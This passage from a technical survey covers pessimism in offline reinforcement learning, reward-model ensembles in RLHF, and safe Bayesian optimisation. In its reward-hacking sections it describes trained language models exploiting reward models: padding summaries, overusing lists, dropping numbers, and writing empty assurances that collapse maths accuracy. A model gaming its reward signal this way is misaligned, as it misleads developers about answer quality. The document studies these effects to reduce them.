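The target depends on the estimated value of the next state $s'$. This works as long as training also corrects that estimate, which requires some experience of acting from $s'$.

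Suppose every recorded state is at position 0 in a corridor, the agent can move one place to the right at each step, and rollouts last two steps. Rollouts can then reach position 2, but the training data contain only steps that start at 0 or 1. If the reward is 0.1 per step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the true value of every position is 10. If the network's initial estimate for position 2 is 50, the estimates for moving right rise to 49.6 from position 1 and 49.2 from position 0, and the policy learns to head for position 2. An agent in the real corridor would receive the ordinary reward there and revise the estimate, but imagined rollouts always end when they reach position 2, so they never correct it.

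Sims and colleagues call position 2 an edge-of-reach state, meaning a rollout can reach it on the last step but never earlier, under any policy. The error in this example would stay the same size with a lookup table, but with a neural network, raising the estimate for position 1 can also raise the estimate for its neighbour, position 2, which raises the next target, and so on.

Their measurements fit this explanation. Without a penalty, the estimated values on D4RL climbed past $10^{10}$, while the imagined rewards averaged between about 2 and 5 per step and were no higher than the true rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards of this size add up to values of a few hundred. A value of $10^{10}$ would require predicted rewards of about $10^8$ at every step, so false rewards in the model cannot have been the cause.

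Sims and colleagues also built a simple test in which an agent moves around a plane, starting somewhere in a central square. The model was perfect, but rollouts lasted 10 steps instead of the full 30. The trained policy ignored the rewards and headed for an arbitrary point at the edge of its reach. When they inserted the correct values only at the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned the task.

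The old penalties probably helped because the networks tend to be most uncertain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. MOPO's penalty was an imprecise remedy because it correlated only moderately with a measure that identifies these states, with coefficients between 0.27 and 0.49 on three datasets. The penalty would also weaken as models improved.

Model errors can still cause harm of their own. Sims and colleagues note that learned models are highly accurate on the main benchmarks, but expect the two problems to occur together elsewhere. In Lutter and colleagues' experiment, the planner tried to pass a ball through the bottom of a cup because the model's physics were wrong.

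Sims and colleagues' remedy, reach-aware value learning (RAVL), applies pessimism to the values instead of the model. It trains several value networks, usually ten, and uses their lowest estimate in each target. The networks are never trained on actions from edge-of-reach states, so their estimates there vary widely and the lowest is likely to be modest. Elsewhere they mostly agree, so taking the lowest makes little difference. RAVL averaged 94 with the learned models and 96 with the true ones. However, they retuned one of RAVL's settings for the true models, whereas MOBILE's penalty weight has no effect when the penalty is zero. On a separate benchmark where the agent sees only images, RAVL did better when combined with a penalty for model uncertainty.

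### Why value networks need separate targets

RAVL trains all its value networks toward the same pessimistic target. Two years earlier, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, had shown that shared targets can make estimates too high instead of too low. They studied methods that learn values directly from the data, without a dynamics model. A designer can add pessimism to such a method during training, by combining the networks' estimates into one low target for all of them. Or each network $i$ can train toward its own target, $r + \gamma\, Q_i(s', \pi(s'))$, and the method combines the estimates only when it chooses actions:

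$$Q_{\text{low}}(s,a) = \text{mean}_i\, Q_i(s,a) - \text{std}_i\, Q_i(s,a).$$

The difference matters because training a network on one state and action also changes its estimates for others, sometimes in the opposite direction. If lowering the estimate for a recorded action by 2 raises the estimate for an unrecorded one by 1, a shared target that penalises the recorded action by 2 gives the unrecorded action a bonus of 1. With separate targets, each network's errors persist through the whole calculation, and the penalty is the spread of the final estimates, which cannot be negative.

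Ghasemipour and colleagues prove this for infinitely wide networks. They also ran 1,000 simulations with simple linear models and discarded any in which the estimates might diverge. In 221 of the simulations, shared targets produced a bonus for at least one state and action.

The effect was large in a set of maze tasks, where an ant robot must combine parts of different recorded journeys to reach a goal. In the two versions of the largest maze, separate targets scored 73 and 71, while the best earlier method scored 40 and 48. Shared targets failed completely on the maze tasks, although the two implementations differed by only two lines of code. Ensembles whose members share most of their weights to save computation were also unreliable. Shared errors cause similar problems in ensembles of reward models.

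Sharing targets did less harm on the locomotion tasks. With four networks, using the lowest estimate as a shared target did as well as using separate targets, but with 64 networks its performance dropped sharply on 7 of 12 datasets. RAVL may succeed with shared targets because Sims and colleagues tested it on locomotion, mostly with ten networks, and added a training term that keeps the networks different from one another. Their results do not establish that it would work in the mazes.

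Separate targets are not always enough either. When the data contained only expert behaviour, Ghasemipour and colleagues had to add a second form of pessimism, which lowers the value of the policy's actions relative to the recorded ones. They suggest an ensemble needs examples of poor actions before it can make useful predictions about them.

### Planning without a penalty

Ni and colleagues question whether an offline agent needs a penalty. Their method, NEUBAY (for "neutral Bayesian"), treats an ensemble as an approximate posterior and searches for the Bayes-optimal policy, which lets the agent keep learning about its environment after deployment.

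A two-armed bandit whose data cover only one arm illustrates the benefit of a Bayesian agent over one that penalizes uncertainty. The recorded arm gives a reward of 1 half of the time, and the agent has 100 pulls after deployment. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, the agent always pulls the recorded arm, however good the other one is. The Bayesian agent tries the unseen arm for a while and then settles on whichever seems better. It collected much more reward than the cautious agent when the unseen arm was better, and slightly less when it was worse.

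As in the earlier bandit examples, a short test loses little reward if the arm is bad and brings more reward on every later pull if it is good. This advantage requires that bad pulls do little harm and that the agent can experiment freely after deployment. Ni and colleagues recommend restoring the penalties where safety is critical.

NEUBAY extends this idea to problems with many states by training 100 networks and using a single network throughout each rollout, whereas MOPO picks a network at random for every step. The true world does not change from step to step, so a policy can learn to identify it only if each imagined world also stays the same throughout a rollout.

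NEUBAY also needs much longer rollouts. After a rollout of $H$ steps, the estimate of a state's value is in effect

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^j r_{j+1} \;+\; \gamma^H Q(s_H, a_H).$$

The rewards come from the model, while the last term relies on the value network, which caused the edge-of-reach failures. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that term has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. Longer rollouts therefore reduce the influence of the value network's errors but give the model's errors more time to build up.

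Ni and colleagues control model errors in two ways. They normalise the signals inside each network, which limits how far a predicted state can move in one step. Without this, predictions on one half-cheetah dataset diverged after about ten steps. They also end a rollout when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. On most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the longest quarter of rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task.

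NEUBAY still uses uncertainty to decide when to end a model rollout, but it then fills in the estimated value of the remaining steps, whereas HALT assigns them a pessimistic value. This makes early stopping risky. When Ni and colleagues ended rollouts at the 99th percentile of recorded disagreement instead of the maximum, the average score on D4RL locomotion fell from 80 to 45. At the 90th percentile, which ended rollouts earliest, the score fell to about 23 and the value estimates were the most inflated.

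### Where conservative methods still win

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets from four benchmarks. The table compares its average scores with those of the best conservative method that also learns a model.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (a robotic hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
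| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had a lower average on every benchmark, though only slightly on the first. It scored highest of any method on seven individual datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant.

The bandit example suggests that NEUBAY should do best with poor data, but the results support this only in part. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of the 7 medium-quality datasets that covered a moderate range of behaviour, and only 3 of the 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. Ni and colleagues suggest that the ensemble may approximate the posterior poorly when the data are narrow. In the mazes, the agent also receives a reward only at the goal, so it has little to guide its exploration.

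When penalties were added back into NEUBAY, no single penalty level worked well for all the datasets. Small penalties left the D4RL locomotion average almost unchanged, and the largest reduced it from 80 to 57. On one hopper dataset, a suitable penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. But in the four mazes where NEUBAY had any success, even the smallest penalty cut the average from 43 to 5.

Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings separately for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, and Yu and colleagues chose MOPO's penalty and rollout length the same way. A designer who has only a fixed dataset can't run these tests. Because the practice is common in the field, published scores probably overstate how well such methods would do for that designer.

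### Choosing the level of caution after deployment

If an agent can keep learning after deployment, its designer can postpone the choice between optimistic and pessimistic policies. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two in agents that train on a fixed dataset and then continue learning online. Its optimistic policies seek a high predicted return but get no bonus for visiting uncertain states, while its pessimistic policies stay where the model is confident. The pessimistic policies did better when the online task matched the data, and the optimistic ones did better when the task had changed. The same pattern appeared in four further comparisons.

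The paper's method, HiP3, therefore trains a pool of policies with different levels of caution. It tries them briefly on the new task, keeps the best few, and uses a bandit algorithm to choose among them at every step. After 100,000 online steps on D4RL locomotion, HiP3 averaged 89 on the original tasks and 77 on versions with altered gravity, friction, noise and rewards. The runner-up in the main comparison, MBPO, averaged 72 and 59. MBPO had no offline training, yet it outscored three methods that did. It also learns a model, which those three do not, so offline pessimism may not fully explain their lower scores.

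HiP3 kept varying its level of caution. On the altered tasks, its most frequently chosen policy accounted for 42% of steps on average and never more than 62%. On four of these tasks, a version whose policies each maximised a fixed weighted sum of predicted return and confidence averaged 63, compared with 82 for HiP3.

These results fit Sentenac and colleagues' finding that the advantage of pessimism fades as an agent gains its own experience. During offline training, HiP3 still depends on the learned model for both predicted return and confidence. If the model is badly biased, a policy that looks cautious offline may not be. HiP3's performance also drops at first when online learning begins, which would be a serious drawback where early mistakes are harmful.

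## Reward models that share the same errors

In offline learning, ensembles of dynamics models estimate how the world will respond to an action. When a language model writes an answer, the effect of each action is known exactly, because each word is added to the text. The reward, meaning how good people would find the answer, is uncertain. Asking a person to grade every answer would be far too slow, so developers train a reward model to predict the grades. They can then use an ensemble of reward models to be pessimistic about the reward, much as they would about the dynamics, but this has the same weakness when all the members make the same error.

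### Optimising against a learned reward

The data usually consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. The reward model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and training adjusts the scores to fit the rule

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

A lead of one point thus corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred.

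Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes $N$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training changes the language model itself, with the objective

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement.

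Both methods search for high scores, so both tend to find the reward model's mistakes. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is no good but contains a trick that earns it the top score. Best-of-10 returns such an answer about 1% of the time, and best-of-1,000 about 63%. With more search, the score keeps rising while true quality peaks and then falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

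### Scoring with several reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and compared three ways of combining their scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$. One was the plain mean. The two pessimistic rules were

$$\min_i r_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{mean}_i\, r_i - \lambda\, \text{var}_i\, r_i.$$

If eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 1 and the other two give it 0, the mean is 0.8 and the minimum is 0. The variance is 0.16, so the second rule gives 0.64 with $\lambda = 1$ but −0.8 with $\lambda = 10$, which is lower than any model's score.

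Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, explain this oddity by deriving all three rules from one formula:

$$-\beta \ln\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-r_i/\beta}\right).$$

This is the lowest average an adversary can reach by reweighting the members when departures from equal weights are penalized with strength $\beta$. A very large $\beta$ gives the mean, and a very small one gives the minimum. The variance rule, with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$, matches the formula exactly only if the scores are normally distributed. In the example, $\lambda = 10$ corresponds to $\beta = 0.05$, for which the formula gives 0.08 and the variance rule gives −0.8. The variance is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble. With five members, the estimate is typically off by about 71%.

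Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation, using a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgment. They trained ensembles of five much smaller models on its choices. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, neither pessimistic rule led to any overoptimisation, but taking the mean did when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With those noisy labels, ensembles improved the final result by up to about 75% over a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules still needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation, but a single model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

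These results were strong, but the simulation may have been too easy a test. The large model was a neural network trained on preferences, so a trick that raised its score along with the small models' scores would have counted as a success. The five small models also shared the same pretraining and data. They differed only in their random fine-tuning seed, which set the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the examples.

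### Exploits that every member rewarded

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined how much the source of an ensemble's variety matters. A reward model is normally a language model pretrained on general text, then fine-tuned more briefly to score answers. The researchers pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch, each with a different seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three sizes.

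The 25 models were almost equally accurate on new examples of the kind they had trained on. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining were more likely to overrate the same answers.

Varying the pretraining seed helped more than varying only the fine-tuning seed. In best-of-N summarisation with the largest reward models, summaries selected by a single reward model beat the original model's summaries 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger model. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed and 90% for one that varied the pretraining seed. The rule for combining the ensemble's scores made little difference, though the mean was usually at or near the top and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

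Under reinforcement learning, overoptimisation was most common with single reward models and least common with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. But the larger model used to evaluate the results was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared their errors. Evaluation with a separate language model, not trained on those data, showed more reward hacking.

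Eisenstein and colleagues then read the outputs and found five exploits that even the more varied ensembles did not prevent. On the assistant task, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly half. Summaries of online posts doubled in length and copied much more of the original text. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which left fewer claims that could contradict the source.

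Some of these exploits exaggerated a slight pattern in the data. People had preferred summaries that were a little longer, and training made the summaries far longer than any they had seen. The lists are harder to explain, since they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

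### What averaging cannot remove

A short calculation shows how much shared errors limit an ensemble. Suppose the error of each of $K$ reward models has variance $v$, and the errors of any two have correlation $c$, which is zero or more. Each error then behaves like the sum of a shared part with variance $cv$ and a private part with variance $(1-c)v$. Averaging divides the variance of the private part by $K$ and leaves the shared part untouched:

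$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average error}) = cv + \frac{(1-c)v}{K}.$$

As $K$ grows, this tends to $cv$ instead of zero. The members' disagreement, measured as the variance of their scores around the mean, comes only from the private part and averages $(1-c)v(K-1)/K$. The table gives the results for $v = 1$.

| Correlation $c$ | Error variance, 4 members | Disagreement, 4 members | Error variance, unlimited members |
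|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The error variance of the four members' average and the members' disagreement always add up to 1. So if two ensembles have equally accurate members, the ensemble whose members agree more is less accurate. A variance penalty responds only to errors the members don't share, which averaging already reduces. Taking the minimum score also misses shared errors, because if every member overrates an answer by two points, the lowest score is still two points too high.

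*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error shared by every member of an ensemble. If every member adds a point for a confident tone, the scores are the same as they would be if a confident tone really were worth a point. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence about quality.

They also bound the overestimate caused by searching for the best-scoring answer. If the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overestimate for the best-scoring of $N$ answers is at most $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ times the standard deviation of the average error. With $v = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, this limit is 2.6 for a single model and 32 answers, and 3.0 for an ensemble of unlimited size and 8,192 answers, so searching over more answers can cancel the ensemble's benefit.

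In their measurements, four learned judges reduced error only as much as about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56 between the judges' errors. With that correlation, even an unlimited panel would reduce error only as much as 1.8 independent judges. The estimate is rough because they measured errors against another learned judge, and any noise in that judge looks like an error shared by the whole panel.

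Afrin and Shihab also compared six scoring rules on 120 grade-school maths questions, using up to five judges and 32 answers per question. No rule clearly beat the plain mean, which selected a correct answer for 10% of the questions, although at least one correct answer was available for about 37%. Five judges did better than one by about 3 percentage points. The language model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the questions, so small differences between the rules could easily have gone unnoticed.

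Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion about language models trained on an ensemble's mean score. As the number of independently trained reward models grows, the language model's true reward approaches what it would achieve by training on their long-run average. This is the ideal result if the errors average to zero for every answer. If they do not, the language model learns to give answers that the shared bias favors.

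The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, but the constant can be very large when the KL penalty is weak. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, its worst-case value is about five billion. The theorem explains why an ensemble can help, but it is little help in deciding how many members a developer needs.

### Four evaluators and the same collapse

Models from different companies might have fewer errors in common. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested a mixture of such models in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a language model on grade-school maths without giving it the correct answers. An evaluator read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes".

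When the model evaluated its own work, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as high as with training on the true answers. Long past that point in training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions were full of empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer over and over.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators, the model itself and three others from different developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed in the same way because the model had again found templates that most of the evaluators scored highly. They did not try using the minimum reward instead of the average, which might have delayed the collapse because a template would have needed a high score from all four evaluators.

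Showing the evaluator some correct answers worked much better than adding evaluators. Accuracy remained stable when the evaluator saw the true answer in 10% of its prompts, and declined only slightly when it saw the answer in 1%. This fits Afrin and Shihab's proof that detecting a shared error requires outside evidence, and suggests that a little may be enough. But maths problems with a single numerical answer are a favourable case. A developer who wants to reward good advice or honest summaries has no answer key, and must rely on people whose judgments may share a bias.

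### Pessimism when choosing an answer

Another form of pessimism doesn't depend on disagreement at all. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied how to choose among sampled answers when the reward model is imperfect. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's typical error (the root of its mean squared error) on the language model's own answers, and let $C$ measure how rare good answers are. If the model gives the ideal answer a tenth of the time, $C$ is 10. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the ideal by at most

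$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon.$$

The first term shrinks as more samples make a good answer more likely to appear. The second grows because more samples turn up more answers that the reward model badly overrates. With $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this limit is lowest, at around 0.19, with about 160 samples. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a loss below a constant times $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, where $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ is about 0.03 in this example. They also prove that best-of-N cannot always reach this level, even with the ideal $N$.

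Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, does reach it. It aims to return each answer with probability

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \max\left\{0,\; \frac{r(x,y) - \lambda(x)}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The algorithm estimates $\lambda(x)$ from a batch of samples, then goes through the samples and accepts each with a chance proportional to its weight.

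The weight rises only linearly with the score, which limits how much a rare answer can gain. Suppose the trick appears in one answer in 1,000 and scores 1, while every other answer scores 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal version of the algorithm returns the trick about 0.6% of the time, however many samples it draws. With $\beta = 0.01$, this rises to 5%. The usual KL penalty makes the weight grow exponentially with the score, which raises these figures to 13% and practically 100%.

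This protection works against errors that every reward model shares, as long as the original model rarely gives answers that exploit them. If such answers are common, $\varepsilon$ is large and the guarantee is weak. The best $\beta$ also depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which a developer usually doesn't know.

The experimental gains were uneven. With the weakest of four reward models and 8,192 samples on grade-school maths, best-of-N reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the original language model, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, both methods raised accuracy by about 13%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant, even though Huang and colleagues used the best $\beta$ they found for each comparison.

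Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this algorithm too conservative because it holds back all unusual answers, including good ones. They instead subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from each answer's score. To measure unfamiliarity, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then use its prediction error on each new answer. With 512 samples per question, the penalty raised accuracy on grade-school maths from 71.5% to 81.1%.

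However, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer scored 80.3%. On the two other tests, familiarity alone did better than familiarity combined with the reward, scoring 11.9% against 10.1% on one and 22.1% against 11.0% on the other. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding unfamiliar answers, and adding the reward model made the selection worse on those two tests.

### Can conservative training cause reward hacking?

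Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that caution early in training leads to more reward hacking later. They first trained versions of a language model on preference pairs using direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. The versions used different values of $\beta$, and a higher $\beta$ ties the model more closely to its starting point. They then trained each version further against the mean score of three reward models and tracked its accuracy on grade-school maths. Their measure of damage rose with $\beta$, from 31.1 at $\beta = 0.31$ to 43.0 at $\beta = 1$ and 145.8 at $\beta = 2.38$.

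With only three settings of $\beta$, the results would come out in this order one time in six even if $\beta$ had no effect, so the ranking alone cannot give the reported significance level of below 0.05. The second stage also used a KL penalty proportional to $\beta$, so the runs differed in how cautious both the earlier and later training were, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

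The proposed mechanism has little support either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that conservative training makes a model's answers less varied and pushes them away from the reward models' training data, to where the scores are easier to exploit. But entropy, a measure of variety, was almost identical across the three models (0.81 to 0.82), and the most conservative model's answers were the closest to the training data. The paper's proof also shows entropy rising with $\beta$, the opposite of the proposition it is meant to establish.

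The damage measure is also hard to interpret. It divides the reward models' score and the true accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the accuracy ratio from the score ratio, and adds up only the positive differences. The difference was negative most of the time, which means accuracy was ahead of the score by this measure. In the least conservative run, the difference fell as low as −3 million, probably because one of the starting values was close to zero.

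The paper's idea could still be right, since staying close to a starting model does not correct a reward model's errors. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to test at least five to eight values of $\beta$ to confirm the shape of their curve. A convincing test would also repeat each run several times and hold the later penalty fixed.

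## Safe tuning when the confidence bounds are wrong

Disagreement within an ensemble is only a rough guide to its errors. Other methods use proven confidence bounds, which are especially valuable when one bad trial could break a machine or hurt a patient. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for a device's best settings while trying only those that are very probably safe. It is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial using a probabilistic model of an unknown function. Sui and colleagues tested it on movie recommendations and spinal cord stimulation, and others have since used it for robots and deep brain stimulation. But its users have generally replaced the proven bounds with a rule of thumb.

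### Trying only settings that look safe

Let $x$ be a setting, such as the strength of an electrical pulse, and let $f(x)$ be how well the device performs with it. The function $f$ is unknown, and each trial returns $f(x)$ plus noise. Every trial must satisfy $f(x) \ge h$, where $h$ is a safety threshold. The user must supply at least one safe setting to start from.

In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) extended the algorithm to handle several safety limits separate from performance, and used it to tune a four-rotor drone. They wanted separate limits because a controller that follows its path closely on average can still overshoot. This kind of tuning doesn't need a model of the machine, unlike robust control, which designs a controller in advance for a whole range of models.

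SafeOpt predicts the results of untried settings with Gaussian process regression. This method starts with a probability distribution over functions and updates it by Bayes' rule after each trial. A kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the correlation between the values at two settings, and the kernel's length scale determines how quickly this correlation fades with distance. If the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and a single trial at $x_1$ gave the result $y_1$, the prediction for any setting $x$ has mean and variance

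$$\mu(x) = \frac{k(x,x_1)\,y_1}{1+\lambda}, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = 1 - \frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{1+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance of the noise. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $y_1 = 1$, the prediction at the tested setting is 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.10. At a neighbouring setting with a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.44. The formulas for more trials have the same form but use matrices.

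The standard deviation depends on which settings the agent has tried but not on the results. If the kernel overstates how similar the settings are, the bounds will be too narrow, and surprising results will not widen them unless someone changes the kernel.

SafeOpt assumes that the true value lies between $\mu(x) - \beta\sigma(x)$ and $\mu(x) + \beta\sigma(x)$, where $\beta$ sets the degree of caution. Let $\ell(x)$ be the lower bound. After each trial, the algorithm adds a setting $x'$ to its safe set if some setting $x$ already in the set satisfies

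$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h.$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the settings, and the Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how steeply $f$ can rise or fall. Suppose the threshold is 0, $L$ is 4, and a safe setting has a predicted value of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With $\beta = 2$, the lower bound is 0.8, so every setting within 0.2 of it joins the safe set. With $\beta = 10$, the lower bound is 0 and the set doesn't grow.

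The algorithm then looks at the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, and tries the one with the widest bounds. SafeOpt can find only the best setting that it can reach through safe ones, so it will miss a better setting that lies beyond an unsafe gap.

### What a valid β requires

The safety proof requires the true function to stay within the bounds at every setting for the whole run, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Choosing $\beta = 2$ doesn't ensure this. Even if the Gaussian process is an accurate model, bounds of two standard deviations contain the true value at any one setting only about 95% of the time, and the chance of missing it at one or more settings grows with the number of settings, as it does with the number of arms in a bandit. The guarantee must also hold for each fixed function, not just on average over the prior.

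Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, review the formulas that do give a valid $\beta$. One that a computer can easily evaluate is

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\left(I + \frac{K_t}{\lambda}\right) + 2\ln\frac{1}{\delta}},$$

where $R$ limits the size of the noise, $I$ is the identity matrix and $K_t$ is the matrix of kernel values between the settings tried so far. The difficulty is $B$, which must be at least as large as the function's norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This RKHS norm measures how complex the function is relative to the kernel. For a function built from copies of the kernel, $f(x) = \sum_i a_i k(x,x_i)$, it is

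$$\|f\|_k = \sqrt{\sum_i \sum_j a_i a_j\, k(x_i,x_j)}.$$

A single bump of height 3 has a norm of 3. Four such bumps, far enough apart not to overlap, have a norm of 6, although the function is no higher and no steeper. So an engineer can know the greatest possible height and slope of $f$ without knowing its norm. The norm also depends on the kernel. If the length scale is wrong, $f$ may not belong to the kernel's function space, and then no value of $B$ is large enough.

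Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic knowledge about a device into an upper bound. Learning the norm from trials is also awkward, because those trials already have to be safe. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) estimates the norm from sampled values, while *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) assumes the user knows a bound.

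Even when the user knows the norm, the bounds may be too wide to be useful. If the norm is 10, a valid $\beta$ is always above 10, which would stop the safe set from growing in the example above. Published implementations have instead fixed $\beta$ at 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation that used a valid value, and without one the theoretical guarantee does not apply. *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2025) derives a new error bound for Gaussian noise, since tighter bounds allow a larger safe set.

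### How often the rule of thumb fails

To see whether the missing guarantee matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions of a single setting, each with a norm of 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 datasets of 100 noisy measurements and checked whether bounds with $\beta = 2$ contained the whole function. The bounds failed on an average of 2,727 datasets per function, but the number varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

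A failed bound does not always lead to an unsafe trial, because the error may be in a harmless direction or in a region the algorithm never visits. The researchers therefore ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one function, with $\beta = 2$ and every other input correct or slightly cautious. SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of the runs. A guarantee with $\delta = 0.01$ would allow about 100 such runs.

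That function was the worst of the 100, and Fiedler and colleagues explain in an appendix that they selected it because it produced many violations. Across all the functions, an average of 3.95% of runs broke the limit. They argue that the selection is fair because the guarantee has to hold for every function, and that 10,000 runs are too many for the result to be a fluke. This is a good argument against the claim that $\beta = 2$ is safe. But 29% is a poor estimate of how often a typical user would break the limit, and even the average depends on how they built the test. They set the threshold just below each function's average value to make the problem challenging, and a device with a wider safety margin might have fewer violations.

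The experiments also included Real-β-SafeOpt, the original algorithm with a valid formula for $\beta$, and a new method called LoSBO. The table gives results for different values of the assumed norm $B$. A final performance of 0% means the chosen setting only just meets the safety threshold, and 100% means it is the best possible.

| Method | Runs that never began exploring | Runs with a violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
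|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta = 2$ | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, $B = 2.5$ (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, $B = 10$ (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, $B = 20$ (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

With the correct norm, Real-β-SafeOpt had no violations, but it failed to start in almost a third of the runs. When the assumed norm was doubled, it remained safe but failed to start in more than two thirds. Exaggerated uncertainty sets can similarly stop a robot from moving. A user who guesses the norm can therefore go badly wrong by guessing too high or too low, and a run without violations does not show whether the guess was high enough.

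The performance scores underestimate the harm of getting stuck. Each run started in the same safe interval as the best setting, so an algorithm that never left its starting setting could still score fairly well. A real device may start from a safe setting that performs poorly.

### Safety from a limit on slope

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, does not use the Gaussian process to decide what is safe. It needs only the slope limit $L$, which the original SafeOpt also requires, and a limit $E$ on the size of the noise. After a trial at $x_t$ with result $y_t$, it adds every setting $x$ for which

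$$y_t - E - L\,d(x_t,x) \ge h.$$

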